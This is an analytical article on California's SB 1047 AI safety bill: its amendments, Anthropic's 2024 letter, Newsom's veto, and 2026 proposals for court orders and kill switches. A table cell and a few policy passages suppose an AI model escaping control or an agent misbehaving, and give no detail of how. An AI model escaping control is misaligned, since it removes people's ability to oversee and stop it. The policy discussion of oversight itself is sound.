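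| Remove the catch-all category of critical harm | No | "Other grave harms" remains |

"Reasonable care" is the usual standard in negligence cases and means the care a reasonable person would have taken in the same situation. Calvin, who worked for one of the bill's sponsors, explained in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that the change was made because models can behave in unexpected ways and developers cannot foresee every harm. Under the final text, the four factors were "relevant but not conclusive", so a developer with an excellent SSP could still lose in court.

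The amendments eliminated the Frontier Model Division but kept some of its functions. The existing Government Operations Agency took over the power to update the computing thresholds and issue safety guidance. A supervisory Board of Frontier Models remained and grew from five members to nine. The agency also had to write binding rules for auditors, whereas the Division would have issued only guidance, and the final text moved the first audits from 2028 to 2026. Anthropic had hoped that its approach would make new rulemaking unnecessary.

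### One weak SSP under three sets of rules

Suppose a company called Larkspur spends $200 million on computing to train a model in 2026. Its SSP contains one short test of whether the model would help someone make biological weapons. Both versions of the bill required a plan for assessing what the model could do after someone else trained it further, but Larkspur's SSP has none. Larkspur publishes this SSP and follows it exactly.

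At first nobody misuses the model. Then the Attorney General learns that a group is using it to prepare a dangerous pathogen. In the worst case, the group releases the pathogen, kills thousands of people and causes $50 billion of damage.

| Situation | Bill of July 2024 | Anthropic's proposal | Amended bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| No harm yet | Penalty of up to $20 million, but no shutdown order | No action, since Larkspur has been honest and followed its SSP | No penalty; a court order only if the usual conditions for an injunction apply |
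| Imminent danger | Penalty, and an order to change, shut down or delete the model | The state can step in | Penalty of up to $20 million and a court order |
| Catastrophe | Penalty, court orders and damages | Larkspur shares liability if its poor SSP materially contributed | Penalty, court orders and damages, with SSP quality as a factor in judging its care |

The three differ most before any harm occurs. Under the July bill, the Attorney General could have fined Larkspur as soon as the gap in its SSP was discovered. Under the amended bill, an auditor should still have found the gap, and Larkspur would have had to publish a redacted version of the auditor's report. The report would have embarrassed Larkspur and been useful evidence in a later lawsuit, but it would not have cost the company $20 million.

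In the second situation, the outcome depends on how quickly the state finds out, so the rules on whistleblowers and incident reports matter most. Anthropic wanted to relax both. If a group needs ten days to finish its work, the state could stop it after a report within 72 hours, but a report on the fifteenth day would come too late. Anthropic argued that a short deadline would distract the people responding to the incident. That is a fair concern, but a brief first report need not take long.

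After the catastrophe, the amount victims can recover depends less on the wording of the law than on how much Larkspur is worth. If the company is worth $5 billion, they can recover at most a tenth of their losses from it under any of the three wordings.

Opinions differed on how much the amendments weakened the bill. Silicon Republic's *California amends AI safety bill after Anthropic suggestions* reported that the Attorney General could no longer sue over negligent safety practices before a catastrophe. Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group, said the change loosened legal liability but left the bill's framework intact. Calvin accepted that the amendments narrowed liability but thought the bill still protected the public.

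Consumer Watchdog's description is the more accurate of the first two. The Attorney General could still seek an injunction before a catastrophe, and penalties required only that a violation cause bodily harm or property damage. On paper, the power to seek injunctions had grown, because the final text dropped the July bill's condition that a model must have caused harm or posed an imminent risk. However, Calvin noted that California courts grant injunctions only against wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury, and it is uncertain whether failing to run a test would have qualified.

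In one respect the amended bill was weaker than Anthropic's proposal. Anthropic would have let the state take action against a developer that never published an SSP, or published one and ignored it, even if no harm followed. Under the amended bill, such a developer might have faced a court order, but it would have paid no civil penalty until someone was hurt or in imminent danger.

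## The letter of 21 August and what followed

In July Anthropic had promised to support SB 1047 only if the legislature made all the changes it had requested. Wiener made only some of them, so the company was not committed to supporting the amended bill. Six days after he announced the amendments, Anthropic (2024) told Governor Newsom in a letter signed by Amodei that the new bill was about halfway between the original and the company's own version. Amodei wrote that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but that Anthropic was "not certain of this".

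### Benefits, concerns and tests

Amodei was most confident about the bill's honesty requirement. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI already had plans for managing catastrophic risk, but some developers had none and others had been vague about theirs. He wrote that nothing prevented a company from misleading the public about its plan or its test results. SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to adopt such a plan, called an SSP, and to be truthful about it. Amodei saw "very little downside" in this. He told Newsom that the details of an SSP would be up to the company, which slightly overstated companies' freedom, since the amended text still listed required contents.

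The second benefit he saw was a clearer link between a developer's liability and the quality of its SSP. Anthropic had regarded that link as the core of its July proposal. Third, he expected the threat of liability to increase investment in the science of making AI safe.

Most of Amodei's concerns were about enforcement before any harm had occurred. He was uneasy about the powers that had passed from the Frontier Model Division to the Government Operations Agency, because auditors bound by the agency's rules would check compliance with the whole bill, including the duty to take "reasonable care". He did not explain how this could go wrong, but auditors deciding what counts as reasonable care would probably turn to the agency's voluntary guidance, and developers might then feel obliged to follow it. His best understanding was that this would not lead to unnecessary enforcement, but he found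 the wording ambiguous.

Amodei also objected that the Attorney General could seek an injunction to enforce any part of the bill before anyone had been hurt. He accepted that this power was much narrower than those in the July bill, but called it "a vector for overreach". His remaining objections were that the legislature had not met requests on customer checks by cloud providers, the deadline for reporting incidents and the whistleblower rules. He thought the burdens would be manageable if the state used its powers with restraint.

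In the second half of the letter he proposed three tests for any law on the most advanced models:

- **Transparency.** The public and lawmakers must be able to check whether companies follow their safety plans.
- **Incentives.** Something stronger than public disapproval must push companies to make those plans effective. Liability, insurance rules or private regulators might do it.
- **Little collateral damage.** The law should impose only the burdens needed to prevent catastrophes, because burdensome or illogical rules could discredit the whole effort.

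Judging by the benefits Amodei listed, SB 1047 passed the first two of these tests, though he did not grade it on them himself. He was critical of the bill on the third, and partly blamed its supporters for the strength of the opposition, because they had underrated the problem "until very late in the process".

### Did Anthropic back the bill?

Amodei wrote that he hoped to help inform Newsom's decision, but he never asked the governor to sign the bill. He offered his general principles for use whether or not it became law. Saying without qualification that Anthropic "backed" SB 1047 therefore overstates its position. Nidumolu's Reuters article, *Anthropic says California AI bill’s benefits likely outweigh costs*, quoted both the favourable judgement and the doubt that followed it.

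Still, a governor who agreed with Amodei's assessment would have had good reason to sign. Amodei later described the letter as cautious support, which seems fair. But the company had not asked Newsom for anything he would have to refuse, and it had not committed to campaigning for the bill.

The letter was more favourable to the bill than anything Newsom could expect from Anthropic's larger competitors. Google and Meta had both expressed concerns to Wiener, and Meta argued that the bill threatened to make California unfavourable to AI development. OpenAI wanted the federal government to regulate AI instead. The AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported the bill outright, as did Elon Musk and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA. The equally prominent researchers Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun opposed it, along with several Democratic members of Congress from California.

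### The votes and the veto

The Assembly passed SB 1047 by 48 votes to 16 on 28 August, and the Senate passed the amended text by 30 to 9 the next day. The Senate had approved a stricter version by 32 to 1 in May, so the bill had lost support there even as Wiener softened it. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. An override required two thirds of each house, a threshold the Senate vote had exceeded but the Assembly vote had missed by six.

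Newsom's main objection was to the bill's focus on the largest and most expensive models. He argued in his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024) that this could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), he also complained that the bill ignored whether a system was used in high-risk settings or for critical decisions.

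Newsom's two objections do not fit together very well. If small models are dangerous too, that is at least as much a reason for a broader law as for a veto. But he was also worried about holding back innovation, and a law covering more companies could have held it back further.

Neither was among Anthropic's concerns. Amodei had counted the size threshold in the bill's favour because it largely exempted smaller companies. He and Newsom were closer on whether California should act at all. Courthouse News reported that the governor agreed the state could not wait for a major incident, and Legal Dive quoted him as accepting that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing. Wiener replied that the veto left companies building a powerful technology with "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers".

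### Amodei's account of the failure

In early December 2026, Amodei gave his own explanation of why the bill failed. Charlie Bullock, a policy director at the legal research organisation LawAI, had criticised Anthropic on X. According to the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻's *网友炸锅，Anthropic CEO承认“幕后推动”AI法案* (2026), Bullock granted that Anthropic's leaders had always talked sensibly about AI safety legislation, but argued that people now had to judge the company by its actions. Amodei replied with a long post, which 凤凰网's *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车”？* (2026) published in full in Chinese translation.

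By Amodei's account, Anthropic soon concluded that a veto was almost certain unless at least one large AI company became neutral or supportive. Anthropic was not yet large enough to count, and every company that was large enough hated the bill far more than most legislation. He therefore looked for a compromise. For several weeks he spent many hours a day on the bill, asking other companies what worried them, reading sceptics such as the policy writer Dean Ball and studying how regulation had worked in other industries. He sketched several alternative structures for the law, discussed them with Wiener's team and wrote most of the July letter.

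Anthropic then tried to persuade the industry to soften its opposition to the bill. Amodei thinks it nearly succeeded, but the other companies decided that even the amended bill was too strict. Anthropic could not concede more and still consider the bill worthwhile. It published the August letter anyway, and Amodei called the governor to repeat the company's position.

He recalled attacks from both sides. One investor, he wrote, made mafia-style threats to get Anthropic to oppose the bill completely. The hostility of AI safety advocates surprised him more. He believes many of them misread the politics. In his view, they unintentionally strengthened the anti-regulation coalition that shaped the next two years by pushing too strong a bill and turning it into a partisan fight on social media.

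This is one participant's recollection, and he wrote it to defend his company. Some of it fits the record. The letter was as cautious as he remembers, and he had made a milder version of his complaint about the advocates to Newsom at the time. His account is the only source for his authorship of the July letter, the talks with other companies and the telephone call.

Amodei's explanation of the veto is plausible but hard to prove. Newsom vetoed the bill, as Amodei says he expected, but Newsom would have done the same if what he wrote about small models was his real reason, and then a neutral letter from Google would not have changed his decision. SB 53, the narrower bill that Newsom signed a year later, offers some support for Amodei's account. Amodei says the legislators behind it made concessions until at least one large company besides Anthropic was neutral or better. But it also demanded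 less and drew on recommendations from Newsom's own working group, so the companies' neutrality may not be why Newsom signed it.

The charge against the safety advocates is weaker. By Amodei's own account, the large companies rejected even the compromise he had helped to write, so it is doubtful that a milder initial proposal would have prevented the hostile coalition.

Many of the replies that 华尔街见闻 collected came from people who thought Anthropic had too much influence over the law. One user asked why the head of a private company was designing American legislation. Thomas Massie, a Republican congressman, listed six steps by which an industry takes control of its own regulation, starting with chief executives drafting the laws and later including regulators with broad discretion. He put AI at about step three. SB 1047 fits this pattern only partly, because Anthropic had asked the legislature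 to abolish the new regulator and give officials less discretion. But a law that lets companies choose their own precautions may suit them even if they don't capture a regulator.

### The forecasts in the letter

Amodei had also told Newsom that he saw a trend towards "the potential for serious misuses", perhaps in as little as one to three years, or between August 2025 and August 2027. The abilities he had in mind arrived in that period, and worries about cyberattacks led the US government to restrict Fable 5 in June 2026. Criminals have also misused Claude, as the hacker Trim did. That misuse is serious, but far from the critical harms that SB 1047 was meant to prevent. The forecast was also easy to meet, because Amodei had predicted only the potential for misuse.

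He doubted that Congress would act in time, and so far he has been right. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan AI safety bill, in July 2026. Other House members proposed letting officials order dangerous models shut down, and in September a group of senators debated a power to block unsafe releases. *Anthropic tells California governor courts should be able to block risky AI* (Rozen, 2026) reported that Congress then left for its pre-election break, and that the senators' proposal had not advanced by late October.

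States including New York, Illinois and California filled part of the gap. Newsom also returned to an idea he had vetoed. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) reported in September that he had told agencies to draft new rules, including one for a "kill switch" to turn off a model. In November, Wiener won the House seat of Nancy Pelosi, who had opposed SB 1047, according to The Information's *California Sends AI Safety Lawmaker to Congress*.

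Amodei had also suggested that prescriptive rules like those for aircraft and cars might make sense in as little as two to three years, once the industry knew which precautions worked. By August 2026, the earliest date in that forecast, Anthropic was asking for tougher laws.

### From SB 53 to court orders

In July 2025 Senator Scott Wiener announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* that SB 53 would make the largest AI companies disclose their safety practices. Anthropic supported the bill, and Newsom signed it that September. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, concluded that technology industry lobbying had weakened the law and that provisions on safety and liability had been traded away.

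SB 53 therefore did well on the first of Amodei's three tests and much less well on the second. He had warned Newsom in 2024 that transparency alone could let a company publish a very weak plan and face only public disapproval. In the December post he defended SB 53 as the strongest bill that could have passed, and said Anthropic had prepared a tougher draft. He also said it had made room for Anthropic to promote stronger bills in five other states. One was Massachusetts. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reported that the company disagreed with its competitors there over a proposal for independent risk assessments every four months.

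In mid-2026 Anthropic went beyond transparency and proposed mandatory testing, with a power to block dangerous models. Its reputation with safety advocates suffered in October, when Politico published a confidential federal bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the Commerce Department could ask a federal court to block a model, but no other agency could suspend one. Independent evaluators would check developers' models, and the developers could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the result. The bill would override state rules on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting.

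Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. The draft would let evaluators certify themselves, and Bullock predicted that they would compete to offer the cheapest and least troublesome audits. A court deciding whether to block a model would have to consider the harm that blocking it might do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, whose organisation Encode had sponsored SB 1047, pointed out that the draft did not require the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available. He said the bill made him "viscerally angry".

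Hashim also noted that under Anthropic's draft, Commerce could never set standards for evaluators or define what counts as a safe model. This is hard to reconcile with the 2024 letter, in which Amodei expected that prescriptive rules might suit the industry by about this time.

Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, promised to revise the section on state laws. He defended the role of the courts as a safeguard against abuse of the power to halt models, but agreed that the standard of proof must not be so high that the government can never use that power. Mowshowitz (2026) disagreed in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. He thought the government should be able to stop a model first and argue in court afterwards, because some AI disasters cannot be undone.

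In December Amodei took responsibility for the draft, though he admitted he had never read it. He described it as one piece of a longer process and agreed that it overrode too much state law, but he still defended court review. He argued that an agency that can block models as it pleases may become careless and approve too much, while one that has to justify its decisions to a judge tends to be more rigorous. He may be right, but he gave no examples, and more careful decisions may also take longer. In June the government had restricted Fable 5 without going to court first. Review by a judge might have prevented that order if it was a mistake, but might also have delayed it if it was necessary.

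Anthropic made a similar proposal to Newsom on 15 October, the day before the leak. Rozen reported that the company wanted the government to be able to ask a court to block a model if a review found that it posed "a serious risk". Anthropic was sceptical of kill switches for whole models, which it thought could give officials a "false sense of reassurance", a phrase close to the one Newsom had used against SB 1047. It preferred to disable a single misbehaving AI agent or cut off a particular customer. Amodei had not included SB 1047's shutdown requirement among his concerns in August 2024.

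The proposals differ mainly in what would allow the state to act before any harm:

| Text | Condition for action before harm | What could follow |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's proposal, July 2024 | Imminent, catastrophic risk, or dishonesty about an SSP | State enforcement |
| SB 1047 as amended | A violation of the bill, if it meets the usual conditions for an injunction | Any order the court thinks appropriate |
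| Anthropic's federal draft, October 2026 | Foreseeable and imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control | A court order blocking release or use |
| Anthropic's letter to Newsom, October 2026 | A review finds a serious risk | A court order blocking the model |

An order blocking a release comes before harm almost by definition, and is more drastic than most injunctions under SB 1047 would have been. Here Anthropic had moved far from its 2024 view that the state should mostly wait and rely on liability. But its position on injunctions was not a complete reversal, because Amodei had objected in 2024 that the Attorney General could use them to enforce every part of the bill, however minor, and the 2026 proposals confine the courts to dangerous models.

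The size of the change depends on whether the danger must still be imminent. Anthropic's federal draft kept that condition, so it mostly added a procedure to a power the company had already accepted in July 2024. The letter to Newsom used the phrase "a serious risk", which could cover a model months away from causing any harm. A court that read it that way could act much earlier than Anthropic had wanted in 2024.
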